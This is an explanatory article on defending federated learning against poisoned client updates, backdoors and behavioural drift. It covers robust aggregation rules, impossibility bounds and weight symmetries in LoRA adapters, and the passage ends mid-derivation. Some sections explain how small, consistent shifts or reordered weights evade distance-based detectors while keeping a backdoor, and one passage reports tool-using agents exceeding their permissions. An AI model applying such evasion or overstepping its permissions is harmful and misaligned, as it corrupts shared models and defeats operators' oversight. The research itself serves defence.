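# Detecting poisoned updates and behavioural drift in federated learning

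## How federated learning works and what can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model. The clients may be phones, hospitals, banks or, more recently, software agents working for different companies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their main examples was the phone keyboard, because what people type would make excellent training text but includes passwords and private messages. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models among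 the systems that have adopted the method.

Because clients keep their data private, the server cannot inspect the examples behind an update. It receives only a list of numbers, which makes it hard to tell whether a client is malicious, has a broken camera or has unusual users.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps. The server picks some clients, often phones that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. It sends them the current model and a training program. Each client trains on its own data. The server then collects and combines the updates. Finally, it applies the result to the shared model.

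Let w stand for all the model's weights at the start of the round. Client k begins at w and takes several steps of gradient descent, each of which shifts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on its own nₖ examples. It finishes at wₖ. Its update is the difference:

Δₖ = wₖ − w

The server then computes the new model w′ as a weighted average:

w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

The sum runs over the clients chosen for that round, and n is the total number of examples those clients hold. Clients with more data therefore get more weight.

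Suppose a model has only two weights, currently (1.0, 2.0), and three clients train it.

| Client | Examples | Share of n | Model after training | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | (1.4, 2.2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | (1.2, 2.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | (0.0, 2.6) | (−1.0, 0.6) |

The average for the first weight is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0. The average for the second is 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.4. The new model is (1.0, 2.4). Client C holds a fifth of the data, yet its update cancels everything A and B contributed to the first weight. C may be an attacker or a hospital whose patients really are different, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

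Clients take several training steps between uploads because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds with federated averaging than with synchronised gradient descent. To show why all clients have to start from the same model, they trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged the weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network.

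### Phones and organisations

The two main kinds of federated system are cross-device systems, which train on very large numbers of phones or similar devices, and cross-silo systems, which join a modest number of organisations. The typical figures below come from Avent et al. and Khan et al.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | about a million to ten billion | 2 to 100 |
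| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | usually all of them |
| How often one client appears | probably once in a training task | every round |
| Can the server address a particular client? | no | yes |
| Reliability | 5% or more of a round's clients drop out | relatively high |

A bad client is easier to catch if it takes part in every round, as a hospital might, because the server can compare its latest update with earlier ones. The server can't do this for a phone that takes part only once. However, one compromised hospital out of ten could do serious damage, and it can act in every round, while one compromised phone among thousands may have little effect.

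### Poisoned, faulty and merely different clients

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training. In data poisoning, the attacker alters a client's training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and the client then trains normally. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. This gives the attacker at least as much freedom, because they can directly send any update that altered data would produce. Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

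Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor adds a hidden response to inputs that carry a trigger and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark is present. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the car being green. Khan and colleagues rate backdoors as much weaker than untargeted attacks because they affect only a subset of inputs. But this also makes backdoors harder to detect, since overall accuracy can look normal while the backdoor works.

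Honest clients send bad updates too. A preprocessing bug may invert the pixels of every image, a user may tap the wrong button and mislabel an example, or the network may distort an update on its way to the server. These faults are usually milder than attacks but may well be more common.

Other clients have nothing wrong with them but hold data that differ from everyone else's. This heterogeneity has several sources. People write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia or zoos. Parked cars in January have snow on them in some places and not in others. Two users may disagree about whether the same sentence is positive. Some clients also hold far more data than others. An honest update points in the direction that reduces error on the client's own examples, so clients with different examples send updates that point in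 different directions. McMahan and colleagues allow for the extreme case, in which one client's error is an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over all clients.

The choice of clients also adds to the variation. Phones tend to qualify for training at night, when they are charging, so the mix of users changes as night falls in different time zones. An update from Britain may look odd in a round of mostly American users, even if it would have looked ordinary a few hours earlier.

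### Four things called drift

Researchers in this field use the word "drift" for at least four different things, which causes a lot of confusion. Two are normal by-products of honest training and changing data, one is a design goal, and one is a fault.

Client drift is the divergence that comes from long local training on differing data. Suppose a model has one weight, x, and two clients. The first client's error is x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the second's is 9(x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1 and rises much more steeply. Their combined error is lowest at 0.9. If both clients train until they can improve no further, they return 0 and 1, and the server averages them with equal weight to get 0.5. Another round gives 0.5 again. If each client took only one small step per round, the average would follow the slope of the combined error towards 0.9.

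Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that this drift slows federated averaging even when every client takes part and the gradients have no sampling noise. In their algorithm, each client corrects its steps using an estimate of how far its direction differs from the average. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) still uses "client drift" in this sense. The updates diverge even though no client is malicious, and more local training can make them diverge further.

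Concept drift is a change over time in a client's data, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) define it as any difference between a client's data distribution at one time step and at the step before. They focus on drift that reaches clients at different times. For example, after a news event, "war" becomes a likely word after "Ukraine" on some phones earlier than on others. They also studied the classification of buildings and land use in satellite images from five world regions. The mix of buildings in Africa changed quickly while the worldwide mix changed slowly. After a major shift in 2014, a model trained on all regions correctly classified 48% of images from Africa and 66% of those from the rest of the world.

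Papers use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. Avent and colleagues apply it to clients whose data has different features for the same label, while *FedDAA* (2025) uses it both for differences between clients and for changes over time. It is safer to keep the term for change over time, since a client that has changed and a client that was always unusual call for different responses. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) also usefully distinguishes a change in one client's data from a change in which clients take part, either of which can move the average update.

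Personalisation is a deliberate form of drift. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, compare a medical professional working in intensive care with a casual user rating restaurant suggestions. The two users have good reasons to prefer different answers from a language model, and averaging their preferences would serve neither. A personalised model should move away from the shared one, so distance from the shared model is weak evidence of a problem.

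Behavioural drift is an unwanted change in what a model or agent does, beyond the variation between repeated runs. Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so it takes work to show that a change exceeds this variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured the variation by running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times, with no deliberate change to the models. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether agents using tools stayed within their permissions. Among tasks where an agent strayed at least once in four runs, it strayed in about 83–86% of runs on average. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain that rate, but it is better evidence of a persistent fault than of an agent changing over months.

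Evidence of gradual decline is more limited. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median onset of detectable drift at 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou et al., 2026) describes an agent as a decision policy together with memory, tools, a way of evaluating its own results, and structured knowledge. A new memory entry or a changed tool may alter what the agent does, and a server that inspects only weight updates would not detect the change.

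### Detecting clients and limiting their influence

A server can defend against bad updates in two ways. It can use detection, which means flagging particular clients or updates as suspicious so that the operator can exclude or investigate them. It can also use robust aggregation, which combines the updates so that a few bad ones have limited effect, whether or not anyone identifies them.

The three clients from the earlier example show the difference. A simple robust rule takes the median of each coordinate instead of the average. The median of 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0 is 0.2, and the median of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.4, so the new model is (1.2, 2.4). C no longer cancels the others' progress on the first weight, but the server hasn't flagged any client. A simple detector would instead measure the distances between updates. A and B are about 0.28 apart, while C is about 1.46 from A and 1.22 from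 B, so a detector with a threshold of 1 would flag C.

Some methods fall between the two. In Khan and colleagues' classification, Krum filters out whole updates, whereas the median and the trimmed mean filter values one coordinate at a time. FLDetector goes further: it gives each client a suspicion score and uses the scores to remove clients from training. All of these methods need more than the sum of the updates, but the server can access only that sum under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides individual contributions.

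Even when robust aggregation works, the median discards real information about C's patients if C is honest. A detector makes the same mistake more visibly when it flags an honest client. The false positive rate is the share of honest or unchanged clients that a detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious or drifting clients that it misses.

A detector can have low false positive and false negative rates and still raise mostly false alarms. In a round with 1,000 phones, ten of them malicious, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% would catch nine attackers and flag about 50 honest users. Those honest users are unlikely to be a random sample. Avent and colleagues warn that servers may mistake the long tail of unusual users for noise, in which case the shared model ends up worst for the people it already served badly.

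### Adapters and what stays on the client

Large language models add a complication, because clients rarely train or send all the weights. The common shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheaper way to adapt a large model to a new task. They freeze a weight matrix W₀ and learn a small change to it, stored as the product of two thin matrices:

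W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. (Hu and colleagues also scale the product by a constant, which the formula leaves out.)

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 6,144 entries each, or 12,288 together, about 2% of the original.

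In the usual federated version, which *RBLA+* (2026) describes, the original weights stay frozen and clients upload the matrices B and A each round. Other designs share different parts of the model. *Rethinking Factor Sharing in Federated LoRA* (2026) covers systems in which clients share one of the two matrices and keep the other local. *SDFLoRA* (2026) gives each client two adapters, one that the server averages and one that never leaves the device. *FedLAFP* (2026) also combines a shared adapter with a private branch. Jiang and Sarkar keep the whole adapter private and average the underlying model instead.

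These choices are sensible for privacy and personalisation, but they limit oversight. The server may receive a shared update that looks normal but have no access to the private part, which also shapes the client's answers. Even when the server receives both matrices, comparing them is not straightforward, because different pairs B and A can have exactly the same product.

An operator therefore has to determine, often from the same few numbers, whether a client is malicious, whether a model has drifted in a way nobody intended, and whether the distance used to decide the first two is meaningful.

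## What theory says distances between updates can reveal

Many detectors assume that honest updates resemble one another and that malicious ones differ from them. If honest clients hold similar data, a server can use this to limit the damage when attackers are a minority of clients. If their data differ, no rule can always tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, and some of the resulting error remains no matter how long training lasts.

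Let n be the number of clients in a round, f the number that may be Byzantine, and d the number of weights in the model. Most of the proofs assume that each client sends one gradient per round, which is simpler than the several local training steps of federated averaging.

### Three rules applied to five updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a weighted average cannot withstand even one Byzantine client, because that client can move the result anywhere. They proposed a rule called Krum, which selects the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. Each update Δᵢ receives a score:

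s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

The sum includes only the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ, and the update with the lowest score is selected. If the score counted every update, a few very distant malicious ones could shift the overall centre and make another malicious update near the new centre look typical.

Suppose five clients send the one-dimensional updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and the server allows for one bad client. Krum then compares each update with its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours.

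| Update | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 5.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 14.44 + 15.21 = 29.65 |

Two updates tie, so Krum chooses the one from the client with the smallest identifier. If the clients are numbered in this order, the output is 1.0. The average of all five updates is 1.84, while the average of the four similar updates is 1.05.

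In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The median here is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, it drops 0.9 and 5.0, and the other three values also average 1.1.

### What the guarantees assume

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient g. It also requires 2f + 2 < n and a limit on the noise:

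η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here σ is the noise in each coordinate and η is a factor that grows with the number of clients. With five clients, one of them bad, η is about 4.2, so the true gradient has to be more than four times as long as the typical noise. Under these conditions, Krum's output points in roughly the right direction on average, and training makes progress.

Krum's guarantee holds even when it selects a malicious update. Such an update is selected only if its score is at least as good as every honest client's, and the proof uses this fact to limit the update's distance from the true gradient. Selection by Krum is therefore not proof that a client is honest.

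Yin and colleagues also assume that all honest clients draw their examples from one distribution. For the median, they assume that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness (a measure of how lopsided their distribution is). For the trimmed mean, they make the stronger assumption that extreme gradients become exponentially rare. The trimmed mean also requires β to be at least the malicious fraction α, whereas the median can run without an estimate of α.

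If there are n clients with N examples each, and a fraction α of the clients are malicious, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order α/√N + 1/√(Nn), ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of dimension. Yin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better for the standard class of strongly convex (bowl-shaped) problems. The median adds a further term, 1/N. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and a tenth of the clients malicious, all three terms equal 0.01. With 10,000 examples each, the first two fall to 0.001 and the median's extra term falls to 0.0001.

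The error falls because honest clients that draw data from the same source produce more similar gradients as they get more data. More data does not make clients with different sources alike, such as a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital.

### When the outlier is honest

If the client at 5.0 is honest and holds rare data, the target average is 1.84. Krum's result is off by 0.84, and the median and trimmed mean are each off by 0.74.

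Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a simpler example. If about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1, the true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, even with no attacker. In their experiments training digit classifiers on uneven data, both rules also lost accuracy without any malicious clients.

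They also proved that no cleverer rule can remove the problem. Let δ be the malicious fraction, F(x) the average error of the honest clients for a model x, and F* the lowest value F can take. Let μ be a lower limit on how sharply each honest client's error curves upwards. Finally, let ζ² limit the disagreement between honest gradients:

average over honest clients of ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ ζ²

For any training algorithm, there is then a set of clients for which the model it returns, x̂, satisfies

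E[F(x̂) − F*] ≥ Ω(δζ²/μ) and E‖∇F(x̂)‖² ≥ Ω(δζ²)

The E denotes an average over any randomness in the algorithm, and Ω means "at least some fixed constant times".

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the server. For example, five clients might train a model with one weight, x. Four clients have the error x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The fifth behaves as if its error were x²/2 − 5x, which is lowest at x = 5.

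- If the fifth client is honest, the average error is x²/2 − x, and the best model is x = 1.
- If the fifth client is malicious and only imitating such data, the honest average is x²/2, and the best model is x = 0.

The server receives the same updates in both situations, so it must return the same answer. Any answer is at least 0.5 away from one of the two best models, 0 and 1, so in that situation the extra error is at least 0.5²/2 = 0.125. In general, the two best models are ζ√δ/μ apart, and by the same argument the extra error is at least δζ²/(8μ). Here δ = 0.2, ζ² = 5 and μ = 1, which again gives 0.125.

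More rounds or computing power would not help, because the proof already assumes the algorithm can examine every client's error curve in full. Following the fifth client over time would not help either if it keeps up the imitation. The server needs information from outside the updates, such as trusted data or an audit of the client.

An important exception is when a model has enough capacity to fit every honest client's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so an attacker whose updates don't shrink stands out more as training nears its end. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the exact optimum in this case, if the malicious fraction is small enough relative to the remaining disagreement. Fitting all the honest data is plausible for large image classifiers, but less plausible when two users want different answers to the same prompt,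 because a single shared model can't satisfy both.

### How many bad clients are too many

If half or more of the clients are malicious, no rule can offer a useful guarantee. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) showed that the limit is often lower than half.

They started from a weakness in the earlier theory, which assumes a fixed limit ζ² on disagreement between clients. This assumption fails even for simple regression. Suppose one client has a single example with input 1 and target 0, and another has a single example with input 0 and target 1. If the model has one weight θ, their gradients are θ and 0. The variance between them is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows.

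Allouah and colleagues therefore let disagreement grow with the honest average gradient:

average over honest clients of ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. In the regression example, the average gradient is θ/2, so G = 0 and B = 1.

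For G above zero, they proved that an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below this breakdown point, the error in the worst case is still at least

(G²/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

The table applies both formulas to 20 clients. The last column gives the factor that multiplies G²/8μ when three of them are malicious.

| B | Breakdown point | Most bad clients allowed out of 20 | Error factor with 3 bad clients |
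|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3 | 1.50 |

Among 20 clients, three bad ones are a modest problem when B is 0 or 1. When B is 2, three is the most any algorithm could tolerate, and the unavoidable error is about seven times as large as when B is 0.

The proof again relies on situations that look identical. One group of f clients has a steep error curve with its lowest point at z, and another group of f has an equally steep curve with its lowest point at 0. Either group could be the malicious one. The remaining clients have a shallow curve around 0, so their gradients do little to show which it is. A larger B allows the shallow curves to be flatter, and beyond the breakdown point z can be arbitrarily far from 0, so the error has no upper limit.

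This helps explain why several standard rules failed when Allouah and colleagues gave each honest client a single type of digit and made just over a quarter of all clients malicious. But the formula is hard to use as a safety margin, because B depends only on the honest clients' gradients and the server doesn't know which clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate G and B, even in their own experiments.

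### Sharper bounds from 2025 and 2026

Several newer results build on a measure of robustness from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set S of n − f clients,

‖output − average of S‖² ≤ κ × variance within S

The condition covers every such set because any of them might be the honest one. A smaller κ is better, but κ cannot be below f/(n − 2f).

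For the five updates above, this floor is 1/3. Suppose 5.0 is honest and 0.9 is malicious. The honest updates have an average of 2.075 and a variance of 2.86, so even a rule with κ = 1/3 could miss the honest average by 0.98. The median is 1.1, which misses it by almost exactly that much.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, used a tighter version of this measure to study MultiKrum, which averages the m updates with the best Krum scores. Practitioners had long preferred it to Krum, but nobody had proved that it was robust. On the five updates with m = 4, MultiKrum drops the update 5.0 and returns 1.05. For 20 clients, three of them bad, their formulas put the best possible κ between 1.1 and 7.1 for Krum, and between 0.9 and 3.4 for MultiKrum with m = 17. No rule can have a κ below 0.21. Krum does worse partly because it returns a single client's update,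 with all its peculiarities, so its error is substantial even when attackers are very rare.

All these rules except the median need an estimate, f̂, of f. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) shows how a wrong estimate affects the error. If f̂ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end will still include one of two extreme values at the same end. If f̂ is too high, the floor on κ becomes f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 20 clients, two of them bad, the floor is 0.13 for an estimate of two, 0.38 for five and 1.0 for nine. Setting f̂ high to prepare for the worst case therefore makes the model less accurate in ordinary rounds.

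Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, proved separate lower bounds on the error that more training can remove and the error that it cannot. The permanent error is proportional to ζ√δ for a given quality of aggregation rule. They also designed training methods that match both bounds up to logarithmic factors. Faster algorithms can therefore shorten training, but they can't remove the error due to heterogeneity.

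Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, treated the output of a robust rule as a gradient with a limited error. They then used existing theory about inexact gradients to show that the server can reach the best possible final error, up to a constant, without tracking which client sent which update. They note an exception when clients compute noisy gradients from random samples of their data, as they usually do in practice. The server then has to know client identities to reach that error, which is a problem when the clients are phones that each take part only once.

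### A million small differences

The example with five numbers makes an outlier easy to see, but real updates have far more coordinates, and small differences in each add up to a large distance. Suppose honest updates vary around their mean with independent noise of 0.01 per coordinate. With a million coordinates, a typical honest update lies

√1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10

from the mean. Two honest updates lie about 14 apart, because their separate noise adds up.

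An update that equals the honest mean plus 0.01 in every coordinate also lies 10 from the mean and about 14 from each honest update. Each of its coordinates differs from the mean by an ordinary amount, too. These distances therefore provide no basis for flagging it.

The shift is still harmful because it is consistent, while honest noise points in random directions and largely cancels in the average. If ten clients out of 100 send the same shift, they move the average by 1 in each round, and the honest noise moves it by about 0.95. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 100 and the noise to only about 9.5, leaving aside any correction from honest training. Karimireddy and colleagues describe such attacks, where a small bias is hard to detect in any one round but eventually derails training. Differences between honest clients' data widen the ordinary spread of updates and leave more room for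 such a bias.

A malicious client could also copy an honest client's update exactly. A duplicate check could detect the match but not identify the original. The copy may be harmless by itself, but it gives the honest client's data too much weight.

The theorems reflect the effect of dimension too. With 100 clients, ten of them bad, the factor η in Krum's condition is about 21. If the noise has length 10, the guarantee applies only when the true gradient is longer than about 208. Larger batches of examples reduce the noise, but gradients tend to shrink as training approaches a good model, which makes the condition harder to meet.

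The median and trimmed mean have a similar weakness. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes them as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but with a suboptimal dependence on the dimension d. A small error in each coordinate is tolerable when there are few coordinates, but the errors add up when there are a million.

### Looking for suspicious directions

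When ten clients share a shift, the updates spread out more along the direction of that shift, which the clients' individual distances do not show. In the example, honest updates vary by only 0.01 along any one direction, but the ten shifted updates raise the spread along their shared direction to about 3.

Spectral methods from robust statistics look for this pattern. They compute the covariance matrix of the updates, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and use it to find the direction with the greatest variance. If the variance in that direction is larger than honest noise should produce, they remove or down-weight the updates that lie furthest out along it. They repeat this until no direction has more variance than honest noise should produce.

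Robust estimators from this line of research can keep the error caused by malicious clients from growing with the number of coordinates, d. Suppose a fraction ε of clients is malicious and honest updates have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives an error of the order σ√(εd) for the median and trimmed mean, and σ√ε for its own estimators. With a million coordinates, the second error is 1,000 times smaller. If σ = 0.01 and a tenth of clients are malicious, the errors are about 3.2 and 0.003, ignoring constants and ordinary sampling error.

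Karimireddy and colleagues note that the spectral methods proposed for clients with differing data take time proportional to at least d², which they judged infeasible for large models. A covariance matrix for a million coordinates has a trillion entries, or about four terabytes at four bytes each. For the rank-8 adapter in the earlier example, which has 12,288 numbers, the matrix has only about 151 million entries, so spectral filtering looks much more practical. However, different numbers in an adapter can define the same model, which makes any distance between adapters harder to interpret.

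The lower bound for heterogeneous data also applies to spectral methods. Ten hospitals that serve a similar group of unusual patients would send updates that share a direction, and the variance along it would rise just as it does under attack. An operator can use a spectral method to detect that a group of clients differs from the rest in a coordinated way, but not to determine the cause.

### Protecting the average without naming a culprit

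Despite these negative results, the server may not need to identify malicious clients, because (f, κ)-robustness limits the error in the average regardless of who sent an unusual update. Allouah and colleagues proved that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust aggregation rule eventually reaches a point where the squared norm of the honest clients' average gradient is at most 4κG². If honest clients mostly agree, G is small, and so is the remaining error.

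They also introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which improves existing rules. Before aggregation, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the example with five clients, each of the four similar updates becomes 1.05, while 5.0 becomes 2.075. Krum or the median then returns 1.05, the exact average of the four similar updates. For Krum, the median and similar rules, mixing reduces κ to the order of f/n, the best possible order, when attackers make up well under half of the clients.

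Karimireddy and colleagues propose an alternative called bucketing, which randomly groups updates, averages each group and passes the averages to a robust rule. Groups of two halve the variance, but they can also double the malicious share, because one bad update corrupts its group's average. Bucketing gives more clients a chance to influence the result, whereas Krum alone may keep choosing the same typical client.

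These guarantees are strong enough for some purposes. The operator of a phone keyboard, for example, may care only that a few bad phones can't ruin the shared model. But if one hospital in a group of ten has a faulty scanner, someone has to find and repair it, and a robust average doesn't show which hospital has it.

A limit on the average error can also leave some clients with large errors. If the client at 5.0 is honest, mixing still produces 1.05, and the model works badly for that client's users. The theorem allows this because its error limit is higher when honest clients differ more from one another.

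### What the theorems leave open about backdoors

Most of these guarantees concern the average error on honest clients' data. A backdoor may hardly affect that error, because its trigger rarely or never appears in the data. Karimireddy and colleagues studied only overall accuracy, and they describe defending against backdoors on varied data as an open problem.

Distance from the mean may not reveal a backdoor either. Suppose a backdoor needs a change of length 0.5 in a model with a million weights. Adding that change to an honest update that already lies 10 from the mean would typically increase the distance to about 10.01. If the change is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, it alters each by 0.005, half the ordinary noise. Whether so small a change could implant a working backdoor depends on the model, and the theorems about averages do not address this.

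In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a preliminary theory of backdoors that classifies attacks by deviation, the distance between the expected average of the malicious updates and that of the honest ones. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work best against large deviations. But any such defence has to accept some updates for the model to learn, so they argue that it must also accept backdoor updates with a small enough deviation.

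Against backdoors small enough to pass the filter, Fenaux and colleagues would use a second defence, in which the server trains the aggregated model a little further on a small set of trusted, clean examples. This can erase a weakly implanted backdoor, but erasing a strong one may reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. A backdoor could still evade both defences if it is small enough to pass the filter and strong enough to survive the extra training. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that a well-chosen pair of defences could leave no such backdoors, but they have not proved it.

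The argument for these thresholds is less rigorous than the theorems about averages. It derives them from general observations about how defences behave and gives no formula for calculating them. It also doesn't show that every backdoor update small enough to pass a filter would change the final model. A full theory would have to connect the size of a weight change to its effect on triggered inputs.

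## Measuring distance when different weights give the same model

The distances in the previous section compare models' weights, but two models with very different weights can give the same output for every input. Weights partly reflect arbitrary choices, such as the order of a network's neurons, so a distance between them mixes these choices with real differences in behaviour. As a result, an honest client can look like an outlier, and a client that has learned the opposite of everyone else can look typical.

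### Three ways to change weights without changing the model

The simplest way is to reorder hidden neurons. Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) + 5 · ReLU(−x)

A small network has two neurons that use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons' incoming weights are (1, −1) and their outgoing weights are (2, 5). Swapping the neurons changes the weights to (−1, 1) and (5, 2), but the network still computes the same function because only the order of the sum changes. The two lists of four weights are nevertheless 5.1 apart in Euclidean distance. Their average has incoming weights of (0, 0), so it outputs 0 for every input.

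The neurons in a ten-neuron layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders that all give the same outputs. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) reordered the neurons of a backdoored model to move its hidden features as far as possible from their original positions. The reordered copy was far from the original in weight space but gave identical outputs and kept the backdoor.

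Weights can also change scale. For any positive c, ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c doesn't change the output. For example, weights of 1 and 2 can become 10 and 0.2. The average of the two versions has weights of 5.5 and 1.1, which makes the neuron's output about three times too large.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) describes a similar freedom in transformers, where the query and key matrices affect attention only through their product. Some model-compression tools rescale neighbouring layers before storing the weights at lower precision. If an honest client ran only that rescaling step, its update could be large even though its model behaved exactly as before.

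LoRA adapters have more freedom still. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

At rank 8, R has 64 entries that can vary. Papers often call this freedom a gauge symmetry. Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* that it makes the numbering of an adapter's rank directions arbitrary. The third column of one client's B need not correspond to the third column of another's. The training objective they propose selects a preferred set of directions but leaves their order and signs free.

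### A sign flip at rank one

Suppose B = (1, 0)ᵀ and A = (1, 0). Their product BA is a 2 × 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Flipping the signs of both factors leaves the product unchanged, but averaging each factor with its flipped version gives zero. Flipping only the sign of A negates the product, which reverses the adapter's effect, while B stays the same.

The table compares each version with the original. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

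| Measure | Both signs flipped: same adapter | Only A flipped: reversed adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between factors | 2.83 | 2 |
| Cosine similarity of factors | −1 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of B alone | −1 | 1 |
| Distance between products | 0 | 2 |

The factor distance wrongly puts the reversed adapter closer to the original than the identical one is. A server that receives only B would make a worse mistake, because it would see the reversed adapter as a perfect match for the original.

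These errors can make a robust rule fail even when most clients agree exactly. Suppose seven clients send rank-one adapters and the server is set to tolerate one bad client. Six have learned the same adapter, but three store it as B = (1, 0)ᵀ, A = (1, 0), and three store it with both signs flipped. The seventh sends B = (0.5, 0)ᵀ, A = (−0.5, 0), which has a quarter of the strength and the opposite effect.

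Krum selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours, here the nearest four. Each of the six matching clients scores 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 8 = 10.5. The seventh client's update, the reversed adapter, scores 4 × 2.5 = 10, so Krum selects it. The coordinate-wise median of the factors is also the reversed adapter.

Cosine similarity is no better. It is −1 between matching clients whose weights have opposite signs, but 0 between any of them and the seventh client. A clustering method would probably form two groups of three identical models, and a server that kept only one group would discard three honest clients.

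*Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a minimum requirement for combining adapters: the server's result should stay the same if any client replaces (B, A) with (BR, R⁻¹A). The same requirement makes sense for a detector's scores. The three rules above fail it when applied to the factors. Krum meets it when applied to the products BA, giving each matching client a score of 0 and the seventh a score of 4 × 1.25² = 6.25.

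### When the choice of weights matters

The problem is mild when clients start each round from the same weights and train briefly. If two clients start at B = (1, 0)ᵀ, A = (1, 0) and training moves each number by at most 0.1, neither can reach the sign-flipped copy. If training changes the factors by δB and δA, the product changes by

δB · A + B · δA + δB · δA

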